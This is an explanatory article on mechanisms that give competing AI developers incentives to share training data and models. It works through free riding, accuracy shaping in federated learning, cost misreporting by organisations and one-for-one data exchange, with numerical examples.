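# Sharing data and models between competing AI developers: incentives and safeguards against free riding

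## Why data and models are hard to trade

Data sharing between AI developers means exchanging training data, or models made from it, between organisations that build their own AI systems, such as companies, banks, hospitals or libraries. Models usually become more accurate with more data, and copying a dataset or model costs almost nothing, so developers who pooled their holdings could all end up with a better model than any could build alone. But developers who compete for the same customers have reasons to withhold their data and models.

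The research agenda *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) calls for AI systems that "provide incentives to potentially competing organizations to share their data or models", and lists this as an open problem. Two requests from industry motivated the call. A large bank wanted to pool data with other banks to catch more fraud, and a large health provider described competing hospitals that wanted to train a joint model to predict flu outbreaks.

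Developers can exchange datasets, model weights, model updates or predictions. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as labelled scans or recorded car journeys. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. A model update is a change to the weights that one party computes from its own data. Predictions are the answers a model returns for inputs that someone else supplies. A developer cannot take back a dataset or a set of weights once a rival has a copy. If it offers only predictions, it keeps the model and can stop providing them at any time, but predictions can still leak information about the training data, as Stoica and colleagues point out.

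In federated learning, parties train a model together by sending updates to a server while keeping their raw data. "Server" here means a trusted central party that collects contributions of any kind and returns data or models. Every participant usually receives the same final model. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, report that collaborative data sharing is already common in genomics and online ad targeting, and that hospital networks are adopting it.

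### Copying and prices

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everybody else. Jones and Tonetti (2018) give a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples. Data is non-rival, since any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images at once. To show how much non-rivalry matters, Jones and Tonetti imagine an economy in which every worker could use all the buildings, computers and forklifts in the country at the same time. Computer scientists also call a resource replicable if its owner can copy it at almost no cost, and so can give it away and still use it.

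The price of a rival good rations a limited supply among buyers. Data needs no rationing because, as *Data Market Platforms* (2020) observes, its supply is infinite. This complicates the usual ways of finding a price. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) compare data sales with online advertising auctions. A slot on a web page holds one advertisement at a time, so the highest bidder wins it and pays the second-highest bid, which gives bidders a reason to bid honestly. A dataset can be sold to every bidder, so nobody has to lose. The seller could limit the number of copies, but would then turn away buyers it could supply at no cost, and might earn less.

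A shared pool of data fails when too few people contribute to it, or when those who hold the data keep it to themselves. Using the data does not deplete it, whereas much research on shared resources is about depletion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), for example, discusses AI agents that fish in a common lake or graze animals on a common pasture and risk exhausting the resource.

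### A developer working alone

To see what a developer stands to gain from sharing, one needs to know how it would fare without sharing. Karimireddy and colleagues supply a simple model. The accuracy function a(m) is the accuracy of a model trained on m data points. It rises with m at a falling rate:

a(m) = a_opt − 2√(k/m)

Here a_opt is the highest accuracy that the chosen type of model could reach, and k, which is at least 1, measures the difficulty of the task. Accuracy counts as zero where the formula would give a negative number. The formula simplifies a standard bound from learning theory. With k = 1, a developer with 100 data points falls 0.2 short of a_opt, and one with 400 falls 0.1 short. Halving the shortfall always takes four times as much data, so each halving requires more additional data than the last.

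Each data point costs c, in the same units as accuracy. For a driverless-car company this might be the wages of a test driver, and for a hospital the risk to patients' privacy. The developer's net benefit is accuracy minus cost:

u(m) = a_opt − 2√(k/m) − cm

One more point adds about √k · m^(−3/2) to accuracy. The developer keeps collecting as long as this exceeds c and stops when the two are equal. Solving √k · m^(−3/2) = c for m gives

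m* = k^(1/3) · c^(−2/3)

With this amount of data, the model's accuracy is a_opt − 2(kc)^(1/3) and the data costs (kc)^(1/3), so the net benefit is a_opt − 3(kc)^(1/3). For example, if k = 1 and c = 0.000001, the developer collects 10,000 points at a total cost of 0.01. The model's accuracy is then a_opt − 0.02, and the net benefit is a_opt − 0.03.

If c exceeds a_opt³/(27k), the net benefit is negative even at the best choice of m, and the developer does not attempt the task. Suppose that k = 1,000, a_opt = 0.9 and c = 0.00003. Since c is above the limit of 0.000027, a lone developer would not attempt the task. Ten such developers who split the work evenly and shared one model could each collect about 4,800 points and get a net benefit of about 0.47. Sharing can therefore make some projects viable that no developer would attempt alone, as well as improve others.

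The model treats all data points as alike. This suits random car journeys better than the case in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025), where libraries and archives jointly train a system to read old handwriting. A small collection in a rare script may improve that system more than a large one in a common script. The model also assumes every gain in accuracy is equally valuable, but Karimireddy and colleagues themselves note that a driverless-car company may get nothing from its data until its driving system is accurate enough to pass safety regulation.

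### Four obstacles

If ten developers each pool their 10,000 points in the easy task, with k = 1 and c = 0.000001, a model trained on all 100,000 points falls only 0.0063 short of a_opt. Each developer's own data still costs it 0.01, so its net benefit is about a_opt − 0.0163, compared with a_opt − 0.03 when it works alone.

**Free riding** means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. If one of the ten developers collects no data, the pool shrinks to 90,000 points and the common model's accuracy shortfall rises to 0.0067. The idle developer loses 0.0003 in accuracy but saves 0.01 in cost, so it ends up better off than the nine who worked. The plan in which everyone brings 10,000 points is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Karimireddy and colleagues imagine a government that requires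 driverless-car companies to share their driving data openly, in the hope of safer cars. Each company may respond by sending out fewer test drivers and relying on the others' data. In the researchers' model, this kind of simple pooling collapses almost completely. They add that people who merely suspect others of free riding become less willing to contribute.

**Misreporting** is a risk whenever a party's reward depends on what it says it has. A hospital with 2,000 scans could add slightly altered copies of them and collect the reward for 10,000. A party that submits false labels can also make the shared model worse than it would have been without that party, whereas the free rider in the example above left the others' data intact.

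**Unfair exchange** occurs when one side delivers and the other does not. For example, two developers agree to swap model weights, the first sends its file, and the second, which now has both models, sends nothing. One side has to deliver first unless the parties find a way around it. Buyers and sellers of ordinary goods face the same risk, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions credit cards and consumer protection law among the devices that make trade possible despite it. Files pose a further difficulty because returning them does not undo the exchange if the recipient has kept a copy.

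**Loss of market share** can deter a developer from sharing even when all the others collect diligently, report honestly and deliver on time. A carmaker that gives its driving data to a rival may find that the rival's cars improve and its own customers leave. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that firms may hoard data for fear of being displaced in this way, although society would gain if others used it. Their 2018 draft assumes, without measuring it, that the rate at which newcomers displace a firm rises with the square of the share of its data that others can use, so doubling that share quadruples the risk. The size of the loss must depend on what the joint model does. The banks in the Berkeley agenda compete for depositors, but a better fraud detector mostly takes money from criminals, so a bank can help a rival catch them without losing many customers.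 It could lose more by helping a rival set loan rates.

The obstacles need different remedies. Having an agent hold both files until both have arrived prevents unfair exchange, but it does not show that the files are genuine or compensate a firm for the customers it loses.

### Why payment does not settle the matter

The first difficulty in selling data to a rival is that the buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and a buyer who has examined all of it may no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. It can prevent a sale even when some price should suit both sides because the data is worth more to the buyer than the seller loses by handing it over. Leppälä (2013) disputes part of the paradox in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, arguing that a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant. According to Leppälä,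 the real uncertainty is whether the seller can obtain the information and will disclose it reliably.

Training data is hard to value before buying it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of satellite images that predict the price of a financial instrument very well but are of little use to a logistics company forecasting demand. Neither buyer could tell this without training a model on the images. The value also depends on what data the buyer already has. In the running example, 10,000 points take a developer with no data to an accuracy of a_opt − 0.02, but raise the accuracy of a developer who already holds 90,000 points by only about 0.0003. No single price reflects what the dataset is worth to both developers.

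Agarwal and colleagues propose a marketplace that sells forecast accuracy instead of data. For example, a logistics company submits its past demand figures and a bid, such as $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement in its forecasts. The marketplace chooses from shops' counts of passers-by, fits a model, charges the company only for the improvement and divides the revenue among the shops. This deals with the problem of inspection, but it relies on sellers caring only about revenue, having no privacy concerns and being unable to change the quality of what they sell. Those conditions may well hold for a shop selling these counts to a logistics company, but not for a developer selling to its closest competitor.

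A second difficulty is that a buyer of data can resell it. A well-known argument by the economist Ronald Coase implies that it should not matter who owns the data at the outset, because the parties can bargain their way to its best use. Jones and Tonetti assume that this fails for data because no owner can credibly promise not to use or resell it, so a firm that paid for exclusive access could not be sure of getting it. In their model, a market still produces an outcome close to the best attainable when consumers own the data about themselves and sell it to all interested firms. Firms in the model hold back data because they fear that a competitor will take their customers, a concern that consumers do not have.

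Finally, some data may not be for sale at any price. Hospitals must protect patient confidentiality, and Stoica and colleagues note that regulation can prevent an organisation from moving its data at all. Karimireddy and colleagues leave payments out of their model to avoid added complexity, so its participants are rewarded only with accuracy.

### Rules for sharing without prices

The Berkeley agenda also outlined a way to reward organisations with more accurate predictions. The server would measure an organisation's contribution by training once with its data and once without. It would then add noise to the predictions each organisation receives, with more noise for those with poorer data, so that sharing good data would always bring better service. This measure fails when two organisations hold identical data, because removing either one's data changes nothing and both appear to have contributed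 nothing.

Stoica and colleagues placed the task within mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested parties reach a good joint outcome. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, describe it as game theory in reverse, because the designer starts from the desired result and looks for rules that lead to it. Here, a mechanism is a published rule that determines what each party receives based on what the parties submit.

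The same ideas are central to cooperative AI, a field that studies how people, organisations and AI systems can achieve joint gains when their interests partly conflict. Its founding documents say little about exchanging data. Bertino and colleagues mention resource allocation in general but do not discuss data or models. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether smart vehicles could share their video feeds with fair prices, privacy protection and no reason to cheat, and they cite file-sharing networks that slow down service for users who share nothing. They treat federated learning as a way to protect privacy. The field's concern with AI agents is also practical. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent language models mostly do not cooperate in one-off dilemmas unless some mechanism supports cooperation.

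Researchers judge a mechanism by several standards. It is individually rational if it leaves no party worse off than it would be working alone. It is truthful if it gives no party a reason to misreport, either when the others report honestly (truthful in equilibrium) or whatever the others report (strategyproof). An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. It is core-stable if no group of parties could all do better by leaving and exchanging among themselves.

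The Shapley value, a term from the theory of dividing money, is a party's average added value over all orders in which the parties could join. Suppose that a model trained on Anna's data is worth 6, one trained on Ben's is worth 2, and one trained on both is worth 7, because the data partly overlaps. Anna adds 6 if she joins first and 5 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is 5.5. Ben adds 2 or 1, so his is 1.5. These add up to 7, as they should if there is a single prize of 7 to divide. But Anna could have had 6 alone, so she would lose by joining on these terms. A model, unlike money, can be copied, so the server can give each of them the full model, worth 7. Filter and colleagues start from this difference when they argue that the classical theory does not fully fit data and models.

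Giving everyone the full model is also Pareto-optimal, so long as the parties do not compete. But each party's reward then depends very little on what it contributed, which makes free riding worthwhile. Filter and colleagues therefore require only that at least one member of a group receives a reward as valuable as the group's combined data allows. The others may receive less, although giving them a better copy would cost nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues accept this loss for a different reason. They write that, privacy aside, free access to data is best for everyone once the data exists, but developers who expect free access will collect less of it.

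## Pooled training that pays contributors in accuracy

Under simple pooling, the usual arrangement in federated learning, a participant's reward does not depend on how much data it supplies. Karimireddy and colleagues calculated that self-interested developers in this arrangement would together collect no more data than one developer would have collected alone. They then designed a rule, called accuracy shaping, that rewards larger contributions with a better model instead of money.

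### Why a shared pool stops growing

In this setup, the server first publishes its rule. Each developer then decides how many data points to collect and send, and the server returns the models. Developers may decline to join, but they cannot renegotiate.

Suppose the other developers have put M points into the pool, and one more developer, with cost c per point, is deciding how many to add. If it adds m, the next point raises the joint model's accuracy by √k · (M + m)^(−3/2). This gain depends only on the size of the pool, so the developer stops once the pool reaches m*, the amount it would have collected alone. In the running example, with k = 1 and c = 0.000001, m* is 10,000. A developer that finds 7,000 points in the pool adds 3,000, and one that finds 10,000 adds nothing.

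When costs differ, the developer with the lowest cost has the largest m*. Once the pool reaches that size, one more point is worth exactly that developer's cost, which is less than anyone else's, so nobody adds to it. In a smaller pool the lowest-cost developer would gain by collecting more, and in a larger one every contributor would gain by collecting less. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the lowest-cost developer collects what it would have collected alone and the others collect nothing. If all ten developers have the same cost, any division of the 10,000 points among them is an equilibrium, even if one developer collects them all.

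Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that their imagined law on sharing driving data would have no effect. This conclusion is slightly too strong if costs differ between companies. A company whose test drives cost eight times as much as those of the lowest-cost company would collect 2,500 data points on its own, and its model would fall 0.04 short of a_opt. Under the law, it would stop its test drives and use the lowest-cost company's data, which would reduce the shortfall to 0.02. The law would therefore improve its cars but not those of the lowest-cost company, which would pay for all the data.

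Simple pooling also fails to make projects viable when they are too costly for one developer, such as the earlier case with k = 1,000, a_opt = 0.9 and c = 0.00003. If one developer has even slightly lower costs than the rest, it would have to collect all the data itself. It would lose by doing so, so nobody collects anything. The theorem omits one exception. Ten developers with exactly equal costs could each collect about 1,000 points, and none would gain by stopping. But their model's accuracy would be only 0.28, and even the smallest difference in costs would make the arrangement fail.

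### The three-part rule

Under accuracy shaping, the server makes access to the others' data conditional. It knows the cost c_i of each developer i, and so also that developer's m*_i. The accuracy of the model it returns depends on the developer's contribution m_i:

- **Up to m*_i points:** a(m_i), the accuracy that the developer's own data would give.
- **From m*_i up to a limit, m_i^max:** a(m*_i) + (c_i + ε)(m_i − m*_i), where ε is a very small positive number.
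- **At m_i^max or above:** the accuracy of a model trained on everybody's data.

The limit m_i^max is the contribution at which the straight line in the middle part reaches the accuracy of a model trained on the full pool. The server can produce a model of a chosen accuracy by training on a subset of the data or adding noise to the finished model.

A developer will collect its first m*_i points without any incentive. After that, each further point would add less accuracy than it costs if the developer trained on its own data alone, so the server adds just enough of the others' data to make each one worth slightly more than c_i. If each further point earned less than c_i, the developer would stop at m*_i, and if it earned much more, the developer would reach the full model sooner and stop there. No other rule can get more data from the developer, because the server must offer at least a(m*_i)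 at m*_i or the developer would leave, and it cannot return a model better than the whole pool allows.

For ten identical developers in the running example, the limit is the m at which the shortfall on the straight line equals the shortfall of the full pool:

0.02 − 0.000001 · (m − 10,000) = 2/√(10m)

In the solution, each participant contributes about 26,100 points, for a total of 261,000, compared with 10,000 under simple pooling. The joint model's accuracy is only 0.0039 below a_opt. With more participants, each one's contribution rises towards 30,000 but never passes it, because accuracy cannot exceed a_opt.

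All ten developers receive the full model. Under the server's announced rule, any developer that contributed less would receive a worse one, but none does. A developer that cut back to 20,000 points would save 0.0061 in costs and lose very slightly more than that in accuracy.

### Where the surplus goes

Each developer now pays 0.0261 for its data, so its net benefit is a_opt − 0.03, the same as when it worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this holds in general as ε shrinks to zero. The whole gain from cooperation goes into collecting more data, and they argue that this passes the gain on to the people who use the models. A developer with lower costs keeps its advantage over the others, so developers still have a reason to find cheaper ways to collect data.

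The same formulas give the outcome of other arrangements for the ten developers:

| Arrangement | Points from each | Points behind each model | Shortfall in accuracy | Net benefit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0200 | a_opt − 0.0300 |
| Simple pooling, work split evenly | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0200 | a_opt − 0.0210 |
| Binding agreement that is best for the ten | 4,600 | 46,400 | 0.0093 | a_opt − 0.0139 |
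| Accuracy shaping, slope twice the cost | 17,600 | 176,000 | 0.0048 | a_opt − 0.0224 |
| Accuracy shaping, slope just above the cost | 26,100 | 261,000 | 0.0039 | a_opt − 0.0300 |

The developers would be better off under simple pooling than under accuracy shaping with the smallest slope. If they could write a binding agreement, they would collect less than a fifth as much data as accuracy shaping leads them to collect. A regulator who cares about passengers might choose the last row, but an industry consortium would not.

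Karimireddy and colleagues defend their aim by saying that collecting the most data arguably benefits society most in the long term. The model contains no users, so it cannot be used to test this claim. Compared with the agreement that is best for the ten developers, accuracy shaping costs each developer a further 0.0214 and raises its accuracy by 0.0054. The extra data is worth collecting only if users gain at least three times as much from the improvement as the developers do. That may well be true of driverless cars, where errors can kill, but it seems less likely for product recommendations.

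The server could leave the developers some of the surplus by choosing a steeper slope. With a slope of twice the cost, it still collects 176,000 points, and each developer is clearly better off than alone. The server would probably have to leave them some surplus in practice, since a developer that gains nothing from joining will stay out if membership brings any expense the model omits, such as legal fees.

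### Tasks too costly for one developer

When m* is zero, the first part of the rule drops out and the straight line starts from zero. In the hard task above, ten developers would each contribute about 25,900 points and receive a model with an accuracy of 0.78. The project would be viable with only two developers. In simulations by Karimireddy and colleagues, total data grew in proportion to the number of participants. Task difficulty hardly affected that total but did affect how many participants the project needed.

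But there is a second equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If the others send nothing, the server has no extra data to offer, and a lone developer again faces a project it cannot afford. Karimireddy and colleagues state in their theorem on accuracy shaping that the equilibrium is unique, but acknowledge this second one in a remark. They consider it unlikely in practice because it leaves the developers worse off. That reason is weak, since accuracy shaping also leaves each developer with a net benefit of almost zero in the equilibrium where developers contribute.

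Their other suggestion, that the server commit to contributing some data itself, is more convincing. In the hard task, about 1,100 data points from the server would be just enough to make it worthwhile for one developer to start contributing, and that developer's data would then give the others something to gain.

### Costs that only the developer knows

The server needs each developer's true cost to set both the threshold and the slope. Karimireddy and colleagues think this is realistic for test driving or labelling, where anyone can estimate the cost. Where others can't estimate it, a developer can gain a lot by lying. Suppose one of the ten developers claims a cost eight times its real one while the others contribute 26,100 points each. The server lowers that developer's threshold to 2,500 points and gives it eight times as much accuracy for each further point. The developer gets the full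 model for about 7,000 points, and its net benefit rises from a_opt − 0.03 to about a_opt − 0.011.

An appendix to their paper covers the case where each developer's cost is either low or high and the server knows only the probabilities. The server offers two packages, the full model for a large contribution and a worse model for a smaller one. The worse model has to be bad enough that a low-cost developer will not pretend to have high costs. As a result, even honest high-cost developers receive degraded models, and the server collects less data from them than it could if it knew their costs. Low-cost developers may be better off than they would be alone, because the server has to leave them some benefit to keep them from lying.

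Contract theory, the study of agreements between parties who know different things, has many solutions of this kind for payments in money. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Paid with Models* that using a model as the reward is more complicated. An employer can promise a fixed sum, but the accuracy of a joint model depends on what everyone contributes, which nobody knows in advance when contributors' costs are private. The paper shows how to turn the search for the best contract into a convex optimisation problem, which standard algorithms can solve.

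FACT, a scheme proposed in *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024), uses money to make developers reveal their costs. It penalizes any party whose contribution differs from what would be best for it alone, given its reported cost. A party could easily escape this penalty by reporting a high cost, so the scheme adds a contest. Each party pays a fee equal to its expected gain from joining. The server sorts the reported costs at random into groups of three, and the party with the middle cost in each group wins three times the average fee of the other participants. Losers end up no better off than if they had trained alone.

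The contest rewards honesty only if each party believes that its cost is equally likely to be above or below anybody else's. A party that believes this expects to win half the time, although only one in three can win. A small hospital that knows its costs are unusually high could improve its odds by reporting a figure nearer the middle, though it would then have to supply more data. The test of truthfulness does not cover this case. Bornstein and colleagues drew the rivals' simulated costs from a distribution centred on each party's own true cost, so honest reports were bound to fall in the middle.

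In tests with 16 parties, FACT reduced average loss (model error and data costs combined) by a factor of up to three on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and up to four on MNIST (handwritten digits), compared with training alone. With ten simulated hospitals diagnosing skin cancer from images, the reduction was nearly 66%. But FACT is designed to restore only the amount of data each party would collect alone, which in the running example totals 100,000 points, compared with 261,000 under accuracy shaping.

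### Trusting the server and the other participants

Accuracy shaping also depends on the server's operator keeping its promises, because the developers send their data first. That the operator will do so is an assumption of the theoretical model. The operator must also be willing to carry out its threat to penalize developers that contribute too little. A government agency that collects driving data to make cars safer would have to give such a company a worse driving system, putting the company's passengers at risk. A company might reasonably bet that the agency would give it the better system anyway.

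The rule counts data points without checking them, so a developer could meet its quota with duplicated or made-up data. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the server would have to verify the data, which is a separate problem with its own remedies.

The theoretical model also leaves out rivalry, since a developer's benefit depends on the accuracy of its own model and not on how that compares with its rivals'. Yet accuracy shaping gives all participants the same full model, which removes any lead one of them had. In the driverless-car example, the company with the cheapest test drives would lose its accuracy lead of 0.02 over the company with costs eight times as high. Under the basic rule, it is no better off than it would be alone, even before counting any lost customers, so it would do better to stay out.

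### Data that differs from party to party

A hospital learns more about its own patients from its own scans than from those of a hospital with very different patients. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, tested for this kind of effect on handwriting data. They fixed the size of the training set and varied the share that came from one party. That party's loss fell steadily as its share rose, so the total number of data points does not determine how useful the model is to that party.

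In their model, each party wants a certain accuracy on its own kind of data at the lowest cost. In their example, Alice and Bob both need a model that handles two kinds of case. Of the cases Alice sees, 98% are of kind A, and of those Bob sees, 98% are of kind B. There are two equilibria. In one, each supplies one case, and together they cover both kinds with a probability of about 96%. In the other, Bob supplies nothing, and Alice has to keep drawing until a case of kind B turns up, which takes about 50 draws on average.

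In other cases, even the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily many times as much as the cheapest cooperative plan. Some cases have no equilibrium unless the parties choose their contributions at random. A central planner could assign the contributions instead, but finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Procaccia and colleagues give a fast method whose plan costs at most a logarithmic factor more than the cheapest. If the planner also pays each party exactly what its samples cost, the scheme is strategyproof, meaning that no party gains by misdescribing its data. However, someone has to fund these payments, and the planner has to know what a sample costs.

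Payment by quantity can also reward the wrong data. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large but lopsided dataset may slow training. Its scheme compares the mix of labels in a party's data with a reference mix and pays the party for reducing the gap. If the reference has equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans, a hospital with 90% healthy scans has a gap of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital could earn more by finding diseased cases than by adding thousands of healthy ones.

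If the server can use payments, it can also aim for the greatest total benefit to the participants instead of the most data. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) studies a scheme that reimburses each party's costs and taxes it according to what it gains from the pool. The payments sum to zero, so they need no outside funds, and they lead to the contributions that maximise total net benefit. In the running example, each party would contribute 4,600 points, as under the binding agreement. No party ends up worse off than it would be alone, provided that no party's data harms another's model. The scheme also requires at least three parties to benefit from each party's data, so two developers could not use it.

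Alkarmi and colleagues compare these tax-based payments with payments based on the Shapley value, which match each party's reward to its contribution. The Shapley value is an average that includes small groups, where extra data is worth more than in the full group, so payments based on it lead parties to contribute too much. If the parties' data differs, some can also end up worse off than they would be alone. The tax-based payments avoid both problems but don't match each party's reward to its contribution.

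### From the formulas to real training

The original version of accuracy shaping requires developers to send raw data to the server. Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, adapted it so that developers can send model updates instead. Their scheme, RealFM, also allows for data that differs between developers, optional payments and a value of accuracy that rises ever more steeply near 100%. They argue for the steep rise on the grounds that competing companies will all have good models and the best one will attract the most customers. But a party's benefit in their formula depends only on its own accuracy, so the formula leaves out what the party loses when a rival improves.

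In tests with 16 parties on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, RealFM raised contributions by up to four orders of magnitude and the server's benefit by up to five, compared with a version in which benefit rises linearly with accuracy. The researchers calculated these contributions rather than observing participants' choices. They trained models separately and jointly, then worked out how much extra data the rule would induce each party to contribute for the difference in accuracy. Much of the increase comes from the assumed value of accuracy. Bornstein and colleagues use a formula in which an improvement from 98% to 99% is worth about 50,000 times as much as one from 48% to 49%. On MNIST, joint training improved accuracy by only a couple of percentage points.

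Unlike the original scheme, RealFM also leaves room for a party to keep a better model than it earned. In federated learning, the server sends every party the current joint model in each round, which the parties need to compute their updates. A party that keeps the copy from the last round already has almost the full model, so giving it a degraded version at the end achieves little. RealFM assumes that parties keep only the model they receive as their reward. For dishonest parties, it suggests training models of different sizes, so that a small contributor never handles the largest one.

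Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, let each party adjust the size of its dataset in every training round, towards the amount that gives it the greatest net benefit. They prove that under certain conditions the amounts settle at an equilibrium while the joint model improves, and they observed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The method does not improve the equilibrium itself, so ten identical developers under simple pooling would still end up with 10,000 points in total, although a second version of the algorithm could steer them towards an even split of the work.

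*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep parties from leaving during training. For a hospital with unusual patients, the joint model may be less accurate than the model it already has. Each party tells the server what accuracy it requires to stay, and how the joint model's accuracy on its own data would change if its updates counted for more or less. The server then weights the updates to satisfy as many parties as it can. The method assumes that these reports are honest and ignores the costs of taking part, so it helps to keep members but gives them no reason to collect more data.

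## One-for-one data exchange

Accuracy shaping requires the server to know every developer's costs, and under the basic rule the developers gain nothing from cooperating. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) analyse a rule that avoids both problems under certain conditions. Any two parties swap data points one for one, up to the number held by the party that collected fewer. The rule is meant for hospitals and research consortia, which are often not allowed to sell their data. Because the parties exchange data rather than a finished model, each can train whatever model it needs.

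### The contract

Developer i collects x_i points at a cost of c_i each, and receives min(x_i, x_j) points from every other developer j. In total it holds

t_i = x_i + Σ min(x_i, x_j), summed over all other developers j

and its net benefit is

u_i = b_i(t_i) − c_i · x_i

where b_i(t) is the value to developer i of holding t points. Developers may value data differently, but for each of them an additional point must never be worth more than the one before.

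Suppose three developers collect 2,000, 5,000 and 9,000 data points. The smallest collector receives 2,000 points from each of the others and ends up with 6,000. The middle one receives 2,000 from the smallest and 5,000 from the largest, and ends up with 12,000. The largest also receives 2,000 and 5,000, and ends up with 16,000. A fourth developer that collected no data would not receive any from the others.

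If the middle developer collects one more point, it can swap that point with the largest collector, so it gains two. The largest collector has nobody left to swap with and gains only the point it collects. In general, a developer with K − 1 others above it gains K points for the cost of one, and it stops once a further point is worth less than c_i/K. In the running example, where a lone developer collects m* = 10,000 points, it stops at a total of

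s(K) = K^(2/3) · m*

This comes to 10,000 points with nobody above it, about 15,900 with one other developer above it and about 46,400 with nine.

### How efforts come to reinforce each other

Take two developers with the costs of the running example. The first one's best response to the second is as follows:

| Second developer collects | First developer collects | First developer holds |
|---|---|---|
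| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| 9,000 | 7,937 | 15,874 |

Up to 5,000 points, the second developer's data replaces data that the first would otherwise have collected, just as in simple pooling. Beyond that, the first developer has to match the second's points to receive them, which is worthwhile because every point it collects brings in another. As the second developer's dataset grows, the first collects less and then more, while the total it holds never falls.

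Hakim and colleagues therefore describe the game by the total number of data points each developer holds. One more point costs a developer c_i divided by the number of developers, including itself, that hold at least as much as it does. This number can only grow when others raise their totals, so a further point becomes cheaper and the developer has more reason to raise its own total. Economists call a game with this property supermodular. Describing the game by totals does not change the game itself, because each set of totals corresponds to exactly one set of collected amounts.

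Theorems on supermodular games then guarantee an equilibrium in which no developer has to choose at random, and a largest equilibrium, in which every developer holds at least as much data as in any other. A developer is never worse off when the others hold more data, because it can then reach any given total by collecting the same amount or less. Every developer is therefore at least as well off in the largest equilibrium as in any other.

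### Finding the best equilibrium

General methods for supermodular games can be very slow. Hakim and colleagues give a procedure whose running time grows only with the square of the number of developers. It finds the developer that would stop first if all the others kept collecting, and fixes that developer's total at that point. It then repeats this for the remaining developers, lowering K by one each time, and never gives a later developer a smaller total than an earlier one.

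For example, suppose two developers have the usual costs and a third has costs eight times as high, so that it would collect 2,500 points alone. With K = 3, the high-cost developer would stop at 5,200 points and the others at 20,800. The procedure fixes the high-cost developer at 5,200, of which it collects 1,733 itself. With K = 2, the next developer stops at 15,874, and the last one, which may not have fewer points, also stops there. These two collect 7,070 points each. All three gain compared with working alone. The high-cost developer's net benefit rises from a_opt − 0.060 to a_opt − 0.042, and that of each of the other two rises from a_opt − 0.030 to a_opt − 0.023.

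Hakim and colleagues also prove that this equilibrium is Pareto-optimal among all possible combinations of collected amounts. Equilibria of supermodular games are not always Pareto-optimal, because the players might all do better by changing their choices together. But the proof compares only outcomes that the one-for-one rule allows. In the example, the high-cost developer holds only 5,200 of the almost 15,900 points that the three have collected. Giving it the rest for free would reduce its shortfall in accuracy from 0.028 to 0.016 without harming the others, as long as they do not compete with it. The contract excludes such gifts because a developer that expected one would collect less.

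### Ten identical developers

With ten identical developers, K starts at 10 and the procedure gives each developer a total of 10^(2/3) · 10,000, or about 46,400 points. Each collects a tenth of that, about 4,640. Accuracy falls short of a_opt by 2/√46,400 = 0.0093, and collecting the data costs each developer 0.0046, which leaves a net benefit of about a_opt − 0.0139.

This is also the outcome of the binding agreement that is best for the ten. If they agreed to collect x points each and pool them all, each would have a net benefit of a(10x) − cx. This is highest where ten times the value of a further point equals c. Under the one-for-one rule, a developer that collects one point fewer also loses a point from each of the nine others. It therefore weighs the value of ten points against the cost of one, exactly as the group would. With n developers, the same calculation gives each a net benefit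 of

a_opt − 3(kc)^(1/3) / n^(1/3)

so eight developers are enough to halve the gap between a lone developer's net benefit and a_opt.

The contract alone does not ensure this result, because other equilibria exist. Any common level between 1,000 and about 4,640 points is stable. If all ten have collected 1,000, a developer that collects one more has nobody to swap it with, and the extra point alone is not worth the cost of collecting it. The developers are then no better off than under simple pooling with the work split evenly. To reach the best equilibrium, somebody has to calculate it and tell the developers what to collect.

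The theorems don't cover the earlier task that was too costly for one developer, because the first data points collected for it are worthless and later ones are not. Splitting the work evenly, which makes the task viable for ten developers, is still an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for all ten to collect nothing, as under accuracy shaping. Unlike in that case, the developers here would gain a lot by moving together to the even split.

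### When developers report honestly

To calculate the equilibrium, a coordinator needs to know the total at which each developer would stop for each value of K. These totals depend on costs and benefits that only the developer knows. Hakim and colleagues ask whether developers would report their totals honestly under three degrees of enforcement.

Under full enforcement, every developer must submit exactly the number of data points that the coordinator calculates. Under partial enforcement, a developer that submits fewer receives nothing from the others, and one that submits more gets credit only for the calculated number, though a developer may still collect more data for its own use. In both cases, no developer gains by misreporting if the others are honest. Under full enforcement, the proof holds whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof, which is a stronger result than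 the theorem's wording suggests.

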